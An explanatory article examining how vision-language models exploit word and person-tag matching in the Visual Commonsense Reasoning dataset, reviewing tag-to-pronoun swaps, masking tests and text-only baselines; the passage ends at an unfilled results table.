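# Testing vision-language models for shortcuts by altering names, pronouns, person tags and masked words

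## Person tags, multiple-choice questions about images, and what counts as a shortcut

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text and produces or selects text. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions about pictures and treat a right answer as a sign that the model has worked out what the picture shows. But if the right option repeats words from the question and the wrong options do not, a model can score well by matching words while making little use of the picture. One way to check for this is to alter a few words at evaluation time (a pronoun, a name, a tag that points to a person in the image, a word hidden behind a placeholder) and see whether the model's choice changes when, and only when, it should.

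This work centres on the Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) dataset, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built from about 110,000 film stills and 290,000 questions in *From Recognition to Cognition*. The questions are rarely about plain appearance. They ask why someone is pointing, how two people are related, or what will happen next, and 38% are "why" or "how" questions.

### What a VCR item contains

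Each item has an image, a list of the people and objects that a detector found in it, a question, four possible answers and four possible rationales. The list gives a box, an outline and a class label such as "person" or "chair" for each person or object. Crowd workers saw the image with its regions numbered, then wrote a question, the correct answer and a rationale for it. They referred to people and objects by number, and those numbers became tags in the text.

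A person tag such as [person2] therefore points to one particular person in the picture. Linking a word or tag to the image region it refers to is called grounding, and person tags are already linked to a region when the model receives them. VCR leaves out descriptions like "the woman on the right", which a model would have to ground itself. But a pronoun such as "she" has no region attached, so the model has to work out who it refers to from the text and the picture.

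The dataset has two tasks. In Q→A, the model gets the question and picks one of four answers. In QA→R, it gets the question with the correct answer and picks one of four rationales. Random guessing scores 25% on each. Answers average about seven and a half words and rationales about sixteen, so both are long enough to repeat many words from the text the model is given.

R2C, the model that Zellers and colleagues published with the dataset, combines each tag with visual features from the region it points to, and each ordinary word with features of the whole image. When [person2] appears in both the question and an answer, R2C receives the same token and the same visual features twice.

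### How an answer can give itself away

*A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives a clear example of the problem. An image of a man, [person1], and a woman, [person2], is paired with the question "What does [person1] think of [person2]'s dress?"

| Option | Tags shared with the question | Mentions the dress |
|---|---|---|
| [person1] thinks [person2] looks stunning in her dress. (correct) | 2 | yes |
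| She does not approve. | 0 | no |
| [person2] is a girl and girls like to wear makeup. | 1 | no |
| [person1] is confused and annoyed by [person2] following her in the store. | 2 | no |

A program can answer this correctly without the image by counting the tags and words each option shares with the question. The tags alone are not enough, because the last option also contains both tags, so the program needs the word "dress" to pick the right one.

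Ye and Kovashka use "shortcut" to mean reaching the correct answer by matching repeated references to the same entities in the question and the options. More broadly, a shortcut is any cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the question should require. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) use this broader sense in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* and distinguish nine kinds of shortcut.

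The best known of these is the language prior, a common answer to a type of question. If most training questions that begin "what sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can say "tennis" and usually be right. Ye and Kovashka give the example of a question about how many dogs are in an image, where "2" is the most frequent answer. The answer "2" repeats nothing from the question, and the model only has to learn which answers are popular. This works well when a model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps a thousand short answers, as in many earlier datasets, but badly in VCR, where almost every answer is a unique sentence. A model can match answers to questions without any popular answers, as long as some options repeat more of the question than others.

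Zou, Jia and Bao (2025), in *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, tried to measure the effects of word matching and answer frequency separately. They first split VCR items by whether the question and answer shared words. R2C scored 36.9% on Q→A when they did and 31.3% when they did not, and the gap was much wider on QA→R, at 44.4% against 30.9%. When they split the items by whether the answer used frequent or rare words for that type of question, the gap was smaller, at 29.6% against 27.9% on Q→A. All of these scores are far below what R2C normally reaches on VCR, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to a properly working model. Still, the larger gap for shared words is what one would expect if matching matters more in VCR than answer frequency.

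### Adversarial Matching

VCR's designers worked to remove one kind of giveaway, the traces people leave when they write the wrong options, called distractors, for multiple-choice questions. Zellers and colleagues tested BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, on four earlier video datasets with human-written distractors. BERT saw only the answer options, with no question or video, and still picked the right one between 34% and 46% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

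Their remedy, Adversarial Matching, has nobody write distractors at all. It takes the correct answers to other questions and reuses them. For question $q_i$ with correct answer $r_i$, the algorithm gives every candidate answer $r_j$ a weight:

$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\bigl(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\bigr)$$

$P_{rel}$ is BERT's estimate of the probability that $r_j$ is a valid answer to $q_i$. $P_{sim}$ is another language model's estimate of the probability that $r_j$ means the same as the correct answer. A good distractor has a high $P_{rel}$ and a low $P_{sim}$, because it should sound like a reply to the question without being correct. λ sets the balance between the two. The designers had crowd workers answer questions made with different values of λ and chose values at which people got roughly 90% right.

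The algorithm then pairs questions with answers to maximize the total weight, using each answer once. Repeating this gives each question three distractors and makes each correct answer a distractor for exactly three other questions.

The tags need separate treatment because an answer that mentions [person5] would be obviously wrong for a picture of three people. The algorithm therefore replaces the tags in each candidate answer with tags from the new image. With some probability it picks a tag that already appears in the new question or its correct answer; otherwise it picks one at random. Some results are nonsense, such as a person kissing himself, and the designers relied on the relevance score to reject them. They also sorted answers by the gender of their pronouns before matching, because otherwise many questions could be answered by checking whether the person in the picture was a man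 or a woman.

This removes cues that lie in the answer alone, because every answer sentence appears four times in the dataset, once as the right option and three times as a wrong one. A model that favors a certain word or style of sentence has no advantage, since the same sentence is wrong three times out of four.

The algorithm does not equalise how closely the four options relate to the question. The person who wrote the correct answer had just written the question, and people tend to repeat a question's key words when they answer in full sentences, as Ye and Kovashka point out. The distractors were written to answer other questions about other scenes. The relevance score and copying tags from the new question both work against this difference, but neither step requires the four options to repeat the question equally often.

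The argument about answer-only cues is also incomplete, because it covers one option at a time and a model may be able to compare all four. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on VCR's answer options alone, and it reached 51.84% on Q→A. They attribute this to the correct answer being the odd one out. On their measure, the average similarity is 0.31 between the correct answer and its distractors, and 0.36 between one distractor and another. That difference seems too small to fully explain a score of twice chance, so something else may also contribute. Whatever the cause, RoBERTa picked up cues in the options that BERT had not picked up in 2018.

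### What models could do without the image

A text-only baseline is a model that gets the question and the options but no image. It gives a first estimate of how much of a test is really about pictures. These are the 2018 results on VCR's validation set, in per cent, with the human scores from the test set:

| | Q→A | QA→R |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| BERT, options only | 27.6 | 26.3 |
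| BERT, question and options | 53.8 | 64.1 |
| R2C without visual features | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| R2C | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Humans | 91.0 | 93.0 |

Adversarial Matching was meant to stop models from picking the right answer from the options alone, and BERT did barely better than guessing when it saw only the options. Adding the question raised its accuracy from 27.6% to 53.8%. Adding visual features to R2C raised accuracy by about another ten points on Q→A and only four on QA→R. The text-only models could also match people between question and answer, because Zellers and colleagues replaced each person tag for BERT with a gender-neutral name such as "Casey" or "Riley", which a model can match just as well as a tag.

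Raw percentages understate how little the image contributed, since 25 points of every score are free. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a correction for this:

$$\rho_{blind} = \frac{a_{blind} - c}{a_{image} - c}$$

Here $a_{blind}$ is accuracy without the image, $a_{image}$ is accuracy with it and $c$ is chance. The two R2C rows give (53.1 − 25) / (63.8 − 25), or 0.72, for Q→A and 0.91 for QA→R. On rationales, about nine tenths of R2C's advantage over guessing was available without visual features.

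Matching words may not account for all of that nine tenths, because some options are more plausible than others to anyone who knows how people behave, and a model may have learned this from text. *MMGist* (2026), a study of current benchmarks, distinguishes wording that leaves only one option plausible from general knowledge that makes the picture unnecessary. In its text-only tests, scores reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

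The 2018 scores are out of date as a measure of performance. The dataset's own leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, has had an entry at 91.4% on Q→A since July 2024, slightly above the human score of 91.0%. Text-only baselines are still worth running on newer models and tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it; GPT-6-Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. A benchmark can be built to make answering without the image harder. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by between 34 and 61 points on its basic questions.

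A text-only baseline, however, measures only what a model can do without the picture, and a model that has the picture may approach the question differently. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which words gave the answer away.

### How often the tags point to the right answer

Ye and Kovashka found that the correct option shares the most tags with the question in 67.8% of Q→A items and 65.2% of QA→R items. One might conclude that a program that only counts tags would answer about two thirds of VCR's four-option questions correctly.

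The notes to the published code, *VCR-shortcut-effects-study*, describe a short script called cheat.py that counts the overlap between the question and each option. It scored 29%, only four points above guessing.

Ties would explain the difference. If "has the most tags" includes options that share first place, the correct option can be among the leaders in two thirds of items and still be hard to pick out. The same notes reproduce six validation items, which are enough to see how this could happen:

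| Question | Options with the most shared tags | Correct option among them | Chance of picking it from them at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is [2] going? | 3 | yes | 1/3 |
| How is [1] feeling? | 4 | yes | 1/4 |
| How does [1] feel right now? | 3 | yes | 1/3 |
| What do [2,3] appear to be doing? | 2 | yes | 1/2 |
| What are [1,2] feeling? | 2 | no | 0 |
| What is [1] planning on doing? | 1 | no | 0 |

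The correct option is in first place in four of the six items (67%), very close to the published figure of 67.8%, but it is always tied with another option. A program that counted tags and broke ties at random would on average get about 24% of these items right, slightly worse than guessing. The distractors are in first place nearly as often as the correct answers, in 11 of 18 cases (61%). Six items chosen as illustrations prove nothing about 26,534, but they do show that the published figure means little without the corresponding figure for distractors, which Ye and Kovashka do not give.

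The same arithmetic works for the whole dataset. To get from 67.8% to 29% by breaking ties at random, the program would have to pick the correct option in about 43% of the items where that option is among the leaders. Ties between two or three options would produce roughly that rate. The question remains open because the published description of cheat.py leaves out how it handles ties and whether it counts words other than tags.

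Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that choosing the option with the most overlapping entities gives 66.15% on Q→A and 63.04% on QA→R. When they count all matching sequences of up to three words, the correct option has more matches than every distractor in 66.29% of Q→A items, excluding ties. If these figures are right, VCR barely works as a test of vision, because a rule with no training would outscore both the 2018 BERT, which had the same text, and R2C, which also had the image.

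These numbers may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues give two percentages for each dataset, one for items where the correct option has more matches than any distractor and one for items where some distractor has more than the correct option. No item can be both, so the two percentages should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 95% for VCR, but for another dataset, SNLI-VE, they are 69.77% and 45.40%, which add up to 115%, so either the definition or the count must be wrong. Their trained text-only model is better evidence. It used a more recent architecture than BERT and reached 67.20% on Q→A from questions and options alone, so the text of VCR contains a good deal that a model can learn to exploit, even if tag counting alone is as weak as it appears from the 29%.

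### Two kinds of edit

These counts describe the dataset, but they cannot show whether a particular model relies on the tags, since a model may not use an available cue. Testing for reliance requires changing the cue while keeping everything else the same.

An answer-preserving edit is a change that should leave the right answer the same. For example, the correct answer to "Where is [person2] going?" might be "[person2] is going into the store". Changing it to "He is going into the store" removes the tag that matches the question, but the man and the store are the same. If a model now prefers another option, it was relying partly on the matching tag. Ye and Kovashka's rule-based test sets consist of edits like this one to both the correct answers and the distractors.

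An answer-changing edit makes a different answer correct. Suppose [person1] in the same picture is on the way to the bathroom, and one of the options says so. Changing the question to "Where is [person1] going?" makes that option correct. A model that still answers "the store" has ignored which person the question was about. The original question and the altered one form a contrast pair.

The two edits detect different faults. A model that ignored person tags would pass the answer-preserving edit but fail the answer-changing one. A model that only matched tags between the question and the answer options could well do the opposite. It would lose the right answer when "[person2]" became "He", but would switch to the [person1] option when the question named [person1], whatever the picture showed.

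## Swapping tags and pronouns while the right answer stays the same

Ye and Kovashka's rule moves the question's person tag from the correct option to the distractors without changing the picture, the question or which option is correct.

### The rule

A rule replaces person tags in the correct option with pronouns. A single tag becomes "he" or "she", and a group tag such as [person1,person2] becomes "they". A tag doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman, so the rule first checks the question and the answer for hints such as "his" or "her".

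In the distractors, pronouns and other people's tags become the tag in the question. For "Why is [person2] in such a rush?", the distractor "He used the wrong ingredients to make the meal" becomes "[person2] used the wrong ingredients to make the meal". For "How is [person2] feeling?", the distractor "[person1] is very excited" becomes "[person2] is very excited".

Ye and Kovashka think changing the correct option is harmless because the pronoun still refers to the same person. They think changing the distractors is harmless because these have nothing to do with the picture, so in most cases it shouldn't matter whom they name.

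The test has two versions. Rule-Singular covers questions about one person and has 16,154 items, or 61% of VCR's validation set. Rule-Plural covers questions about a group, such as "What are [1,2] feeling?", and has 3,657 items, or 14%. The remaining quarter is in neither. Both versions alter rationales as well as answers, so they can test QA→R too.

### Where the tags end up

Ye published the test sets and code under the account name yekeren, with notes that show six items before and after the edits. The question in one of them, val-54, is "Where is [2] going?", where [2] is short for [person2].

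| Original option | Altered option | Times [2] appears, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] is going into the store. (correct) | He is going into the store. | 1 | 0 |
| [2] is getting into a carriage. | no change | 1 | 1 |
| [1] is going to the bathroom. | [2] is going to the bathroom. | 0 | 1 |
| [1] is going outside to play after the conversation with [2] is over. | no change | 1 | 1 |

Before the edit, counting tags would have eliminated only the bathroom option. After it, all three distractors contain [2] and the correct option doesn't, so the cue now points away from the right answer.

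R2C picked the store in the original item and the bathroom in the altered one. Ye and Kovashka explain that R2C could reject the bathroom in the original item because that option named the wrong person, which left only the carriage to rule out. (They say that only two of the original options contain [2], but the fourth also does, near its end.) R2C switched to the one option that had just gained the tag, rather than to the carriage, which already had it. This makes their explanation plausible, but the evidence is a single item.

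The fourth option also shows that the code doesn't fully apply the written rule. Replacing all other people's tags would have produced the nonsensical "[2] is going outside to play after the conversation with [2] is over". In the published examples, the code leaves a distractor unchanged if it already contains the question's tag.

In the other five altered items, as in val-54, the correct option is the only one that lacks the question's tag. A program that picked the option with the most tags would get all six wrong, but the altered sets contain a new shortcut, because a program could get all six right by picking the option without the question's tag. Models trained on ordinary VCR have had no reason to learn this shortcut, but a model that Ye and Kovashka trained on altered items scored 78.8% on Rule-Singular, higher than it had scored on the original wording.

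The reversal also affects what a fall in accuracy means. If the rule had turned the tags into pronouns in all four options, the cue would be gone, and any fall would show roughly how much the model had gained from it. The actual rule removes any advantage the correct option had and then puts it at a disadvantage. In the six examples, the correct option had hardly any advantage to lose, because it was tied for the most tags in four of them and behind in the other two. If those items are typical, the falls mostly measure how easily a misleading tag can draw a model away from the right answer. That fault is still worth finding, but although Ye and Kovashka call the altered sets "a more realistic, less inflated setting", a test in which the tags nearly always point to the wrong options isn't realistic either.

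### How four models did

Ye and Kovashka tested R2C and three models from 2019. HGL uses two graphs, one connecting the picture to the answer and the other connecting the question to the answer. TAB-VCR extends R2C by linking more of the words to objects in the picture and adding those objects' attributes. B2T2 feeds visual features and words into BERT together, so BERT processes both from its first layer.

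Ye and Kovashka downloaded trained copies of R2C, HGL and TAB-VCR from the developers. No trained copy of B2T2 was available, so they trained their own and skipped its usual pre-training on outside images and captions. At the time, B2T2, HGL and TAB-VCR ranked 17th, 20th and 24th on the VCR leaderboard. Most of the models above them had large-scale pre-training on images and text, and Ye and Kovashka tested none of those.

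These are the results, in per cent:

| Set | Model | Q→A original | Q→A altered | Fall | QA→R original | QA→R altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | R2C | 64.5 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 67.8 | 62.0 | 5.8 |
| Singular | HGL | 69.8 | 66.1 | 3.7 | 70.8 | 64.5 | 6.3 |
| Singular | TAB-VCR | 70.5 | 65.4 | 5.1 | 72.4 | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Singular | B2T2 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 4.2 |
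| Plural | R2C | 62.2 | 59.7 | 2.5 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 1.5 |
| Plural | HGL | 69.2 | 67.5 | 1.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 0.9 |
| Plural | TAB-VCR | 69.8 | 66.8 | 3.0 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 0.4 |
| Plural | B2T2 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 2.3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 1.4 |

Every score fell for all four models, although the edit was supposed to make no difference. On the singular set, the average drop was 5.4 points on Q→A and 5.6 on QA→R, far too large to be chance with 16,154 items. B2T2 fell from 69.9% to 63.3%, or about 1,070 more wrong answers.

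But the four models kept most of their accuracy. A model that only counted tags would score close to zero on the altered singular set, and these scored between 58% and 66% on Q→A. B2T2 went from about 45 points above chance to about 38, so it kept about 85% of its advantage over guessing even though the tags now favored a wrong answer. Tag counting can't explain the advantage that remained. It could have come from the picture, or from other words shared by the question and the correct answer, which the rule doesn't change.

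Ye and Kovashka also report that accuracy fell further on QA→R than on Q→A, by an average of 6% compared with 5%, although the models had started out better at QA→R. They say this makes them doubt that the models have learned to reason. But rounding exaggerates the difference, which is about a quarter of a point, and R2C and B2T2 fell further on Q→A. The singular results give no good reason to think that either task is more vulnerable to this edit.

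On the plural set, the average fall was only 2.4 points on Q→A and 1.1 on QA→R. A single score on 3,657 items has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the smallest of these falls may be noise. Ye and Kovashka attribute the difference to VCR's annotators, who wrote "they" to save the effort of pointing out each member of a group. As a result, "they" is more common than the tags in both correct answers and distractors. A model trained on such questions would have gained little from matching group tags.

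That seems reasonable, and the two plural examples in the code notes are at least consistent with it. In one of them, the correct option was already "They are both feeling happy", so the rule left it unchanged and only added a tag to one distractor. Pronouns that are hard to resolve could also have caused some of the falls. When a question asks about [1,2], "they" almost has to mean those two, while "he" could be any man in the picture, so the plural set should again show smaller falls. Comparing items in which the rule changed the same number of options would help to separate the two explanations.

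The results also cast doubt on an earlier claim about TAB-VCR. Lin, Jain and Schwing reported in *TAB-VCR* (2019) that the model did better on items with more tags, which they took as a benefit of "richer association of image and text". But more tags also give a model more chances to match a question to an answer. TAB-VCR lost 5.1 points on Q→A when the matches became misleading, so at least some of the benefit may have come from the text alone.

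### Does the right answer really stay the same?

The rule assumes that a distractor stays false when it names a different person. This is usually safe for concrete events. If nobody in the picture is getting into a carriage, an option describing that action is false no matter whom it names.

For questions about mood, changing the person tag can turn a distractor into something close to a second right answer. Item val-22 asks "How does [1] feel right now?", and the correct answer is "[1] is tired and concerned". The rule changes one distractor from "[2] is a bit upset" to "[1] is a bit upset". The original was easy to reject because it was about someone else, but a person who is tired and concerned may well be a bit upset.

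Adversarial Matching makes such cases more likely because it is designed only to avoid distractors that mean the same as the correct answer. It can still select a distractor that means something different but is also true of the person in question. Kim, Kang and Lee (2023) built the test set in *Examining Consistency of Visual Commonsense Reasoning based on Person Grounding* by changing the person in VCR items, which makes sense only if it often matters whom an item is about.

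An edit may make a distractor harder to reject even if the distractor stays false. "[1] is going to the bathroom" is a bad answer to "Where is [2] going?" whatever the picture shows, because it is about the wrong person. A human reader could reasonably reject it immediately. After the edit changes [1] to [2], the reader has to look at the picture to find out whether the answer is true. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the items being harder and not from any fault in the models.

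The other assumption is that the reader can tell who the pronoun in the correct option refers to. In val-54 this is mostly true. When someone asks where [2] is going and the reply begins with "He", the natural reading is that "he" is [2], even with several men in view. A correct answer that mentions two people is harder. Under the written rule, "[person2] is handing [person1] a letter" would become "He is handing him a letter", and the reader would have to work out from the picture who is handing the letter to whom. None of the six published items has a correct option that clearly mentions two people, so they don't show what the code does in this case.

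The altered options may also get gender wrong. Four of the six items are about a single person. In three of those, neither the question nor any of the options hints at gender, yet the altered correct option begins with "He". Perhaps the code took the gender from the rationale, which the notes leave out, or perhaps it writes "he" whenever it finds no hint. In that case, it refers to some women in VCR as "he", and a model that checks the picture has a good reason to reject the correct option. Reading the code or checking the items about women in Rule-Singular would show which explanation is right.

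A pronoun also gives the models less information than a tag. In Ye and Kovashka's version of B2T2, a tag comes with visual features of the person it refers to, while a word that names no object in the picture comes with a row of zeros. R2C gives ordinary words the features of the whole image. Changing "[2]" to "He" therefore removes the man's visual features from the correct sentence, and changing "[1]" or "He" to "[2]" in a distractor adds them. The man still appears elsewhere in the input, and a good model should be able to link "He" to him. But a model that can't do this may choose the wrong answer even if it never compared the tags in the question and the options. The rule can't distinguish this failure from one caused by relying on matching tags.

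Ye and Kovashka don't report the obvious check, which is to have people answer the altered items. They rely on the assumptions above to say that the meaning stays "unchanged or almost unchanged". The human score of 91% on Q→A is for the original wording, and nobody seems to know what a careful person would score on Rule-Singular. If people also lost a point or two, the models' drops of four to seven points would be weaker evidence of shortcuts.

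### Matching answers to rationales

Later studies found more signs of text matching in VCR, most of them in QA→R, where the correct rationale often repeats words from both the question and the answer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the question, leaving the models only the picture, the correct answer and the four rationales. R2C fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and HGL from 70.6% to 69.8%. A third model, CCN, went from 70.5% to 70.4%, though the paper elsewhere gives its normal score as 68.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models choose rationales mainly by the words they share with the answer.

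The results don't fully support that conclusion, because an answer in VCR is a full sentence that usually makes the question unnecessary. Someone choosing the best reason for believing "[2] is going into the store" gains little from knowing that the question was "Where is [2] going?" People might do about as well without the question too.

Li and colleagues' second experiment is closer to Ye and Kovashka's. They used an online paraphrasing tool to replace verbs and nouns with synonyms in questions, answers and rationales. R2C's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 52.8% on Q→A and from 67.2% to 54.7% on QA→R. TAB-VCR's fell from 69.9% to 56.4% on Q→A and from 72.2% to 60.5% on QA→R. These falls are about twice as large as those on Rule-Singular.

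The accuracy losses on the rewritten text probably have little to do with matching. In Li and colleagues' example, the tool changes "getting ready" to "getting prepared" in both the question and the rationale, so the words still match. It also turns "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", which is not natural English. When Li and colleagues gave BERT further training on the rewritten text, TAB-VCR's accuracy on QA→R rose to 66.1%, recovering nearly half of what it had lost. Unfamiliar wording alone can evidently lower these models' accuracy a lot. This makes it harder to attribute the whole drop on Rule-Singular to person tags, although the tag edits are much smaller and produce more natural sentences.

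Much the same group later studied four Transformer models with large-scale pre-training, a kind that Ye and Kovashka did not test. In *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) removed or changed parts of the input for three of these models. Each cell in the table below gives per cent accuracy on Q→A and then on QA→R. The "query" is the question in Q→A, and the question plus the correct answer in QA→R.

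| Input | UNITER | VL-BERT | VILLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.4 / 76.9 | 72.6 / 74.0 | 75.4 / 78.7 |
| No image | 59.6 / 68.6 | 58.8 / 66.0 | 60.5 / 71.0 |
| No query | 59.3 / 57.2 | 56.4 / 53.5 | 60.6 / 58.8 |
| Tags removed | 68.6 / 72.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 | 69.7 / 74.8 |
| Tags replaced at random | 73.5 / 76.3 | 72.5 / 73.9 | 74.5 / 78.2 |

Removing either the image or the question lowers Q→A accuracy by around 15 points. On QA→R, removing the image lowers accuracy by only 8 points, while removing the query lowers it by 20. Without the image, these models keep about 84% to 86% of their advantage over guessing on QA→R, compared with 91% for R2C in 2018. Visual pre-training made them rely on the image only slightly more when choosing rationales.

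The last row is the most informative about person tags. Li and colleagues replaced each tag with a random other one, which breaks the link between the sentence and the right person in the picture, and accuracy fell by less than one point. They explain that most models of this kind read "[person1]" as "person" or as a neutral name. If a model reads all person tags as the same word, changing "[1] is going to the bathroom" to "[2] is going to the bathroom" changes nothing. That half of Ye and Kovashka's rule would have no effect, and only the swaps between tags and pronouns could still lower the model's score. So a smaller fall on Rule-Singular would not necessarily mean that a model reasons better, because it might just be unable to tell people apart.

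Li and colleagues don't say whether each tag got the same random substitute in the question and in all the options. If it did, the tags still matched across the question and options, and the models could still have used those matches. If the substitutes differed from sentence to sentence, the matches were lost too, and losing them barely affected the models' performance. In either case, the models made almost no use of which person each tag referred to.

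Zou and colleagues built a test set called VCR-OOD-QA by filtering VCR items instead of editing them. They removed items whose question and correct answer share words, along with items whose correct rationale shares words with the question or the answer. They then balanced how often certain words appear in the answers, which left 1,045 validation items. Five older VCR models, including R2C and HGL, scored between 30% and 40% on Q→A, compared with 64% to 72% on ordinary VCR.

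This result is weak evidence that shared words account for most of what these models can do, because Zou and colleagues also trained the models on only 10,000 items chosen in the same way, about 5% of the normal training set. Any model would do worse with so little training data. They don't report results for the same models trained on 10,000 ordinary items, which would show how much of the fall in performance comes from the missing words.

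### The combined score

VCR also has a combined score, Q→AR, which counts an item only if the model picks both the right answer and the right rationale. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) points out that this lowers the score for guessing from 25% to 6.25%, "making shortcut exploitation extremely unlikely".

Requiring both the right answer and the right rationale doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model that can usually find each from the text will often get both. In the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, UNITER, VL-BERT and VILLA scored between 39% and 43% on this combined measure without any image, more than six times the rate for guessing.

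Li and colleagues question this score for a different reason. They suspect that the models match the rationale to the correct answer, which QA→R supplies even if the model would have picked another one. The models chose the right rationale for about three quarters of the items they answered wrongly, nearly the same proportion as for the items they answered correctly. UNITER's accuracies on the two tasks multiply to 57.2%, close to its combined score of 57.5%, so success on one task barely predicts success on the other.

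However, human scores follow the same pattern. The separate scores of 91% and 93% multiply to 84.6%, and the combined score is 85%. Anyone given the correct answer can look for its rationale without first working out the answer, so this pattern can't be used to tell matching from understanding.

### No results for current models

No one seems to have published results for Rule-Singular or Rule-Plural on a model from 2025 or 2026, although the altered files are public and VCR is still in use. For example, *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses VCR accuracy as one test of how well a model understands particular regions of an image. Zou and colleagues cite Ye and Kovashka, but tested older models on their own selection of items.

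The drops in score measured in 2021 may not apply to current models. The models tested then received each tag with visual features already attached, and they had learned from more than 200,000 VCR items what the dataset's correct answers tend to look like. A model that has never trained on VCR may not favor options that repeat the question's tag. A new test would also have to give the model a way to identify [2], such as a number drawn on the picture, and if the model misread those numbers, its score would fall on both the original and the altered items.

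## Masking single words in the answer options

Ye and Kovashka's rule tests the person tag, a cue they chose in advance. Researchers can also search for shortcuts without choosing a cue first, by hiding or adding words and seeing which changes hurt the model's performance most.

### Empty phrases in front of a question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues did this in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) with an older kind of model, which read a short question about a photo and picked one of 3,000 common answers. The model got 61.1% of validation questions right.

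To find the words it relied on, they used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the words of the question. It starts from an empty question about the same image, moves in small steps to the real question, and adds up how much each word changes the probability of the answer along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

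Here $x_i$ is the numerical representation of word $i$, $x'$ is the empty question and $F$ is the probability of the answer. The credits add up to the probability with the full question minus the probability with the empty one.

Much of the credit went to words like "what", "how" and "doing", and nouns often got very little. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very", and it gave the same answer when "symmetrical" was changed to "spherical". Mudrakarta and colleagues then replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns such as "childhood" and "tweet". The model kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

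Their strongest test put a phrase in front of every question. They built three phrases from words that tended to get a lot of credit and three from words that didn't. None of the six changes the question's meaning.

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| all three of these combined | 19.0% |
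| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| all three of these combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures presumably count a question as right only if the model answers it correctly with all three phrases. The 19% figure is famous, but the 46.9% is just as useful. Even phrases made of low-credit words lowered accuracy by 14 points, so about a third of the 42-point drop could come from adding any unexpected text. The other 28 points are better evidence that the model relied on particular words.

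In the same study, the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, since it could guess a common answer that suited the picture. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept over half its accuracy, so the word "color" added only a little.

Extra words can still hurt newer models. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) had some vision-language models add modifiers to questions that others then answered. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.82% for Claude and 13.28% for LLaVA. GPT did better with modifiers it had written itself, but its accuracy fell by over 38% with Gemini's. If some of Gemini's modifiers changed a question's meaning, part of that fall would not reflect a weakness in GPT.

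### Searching for the most damaging mask

Ye and Kovashka moved the search from the question to the answer options. They trained a copy of B2T2 on ordinary VCR items and had it score each option again and again, each time with a different word replaced by [MASK]. For each option they kept the mask that caused the largest error:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \bigl[-C\log P(v,q,\Psi(a,i)) - (1-C)\log\bigl(1 - P(v,q,\Psi(a,i))\bigr)\bigr]$$

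$P$ is the model's estimate of the probability that option $a$ is right, given image $v$ and question $q$. $\Psi(a,i)$ is option $a$ with word $i$ masked. $C$ is the known label, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for a distractor.

Only one of the two terms matters for each option. For the correct option, the search picks the word that, when masked, makes the option look least likely to be right. For a distractor, it picks the word that, when masked, makes the option look most likely to be right. With four answers, the search takes about 31 trials for a typical question.

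The test set AdvTop-1 masks the chosen word in all four options. This is what happens to the item val-54, "Where is [2] going?":

| Original option | AdvTop-1 |
|---|---|
| [2] is going into the store. (correct) | [MASK] is going into the store. |
| [2] is getting into a carriage. | [2] is getting into a [MASK]. |
| [1] is going to the bathroom. | [MASK] is going to the bathroom. |
| [1] is going outside to play... | [1] is [MASK] outside to play... |

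The bathroom option no longer has the tag that showed it was about the wrong person, and the carriage option no longer mentions the carriage. A careful human reader would find both harder to reject.

In worse cases, masking a word can let a distractor match the correct answer. In val-270, which asks "What are [1,2] feeling?", the correct answer is that they are both feeling happy. The distractor "[1,2] are feeling drunk" becomes "[1,2] are feeling [MASK]", and a reader could fill the gap with "happy". AdvTop-1 therefore does not reliably preserve the correct answer. Ye and Kovashka accept that masks can change the meaning, and say they are more interested in which words the search picks than in how far accuracy falls.

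They also built three sets that do the reverse. KeepTop-1, KeepTop-3 and KeepTop-5 hide everything except the one, three or five words that the search ranks highest in each option. These are the results, in per cent:

| Task | Model | Full text | KeepTop-1 | KeepTop-3 | KeepTop-5 | AdvTop-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
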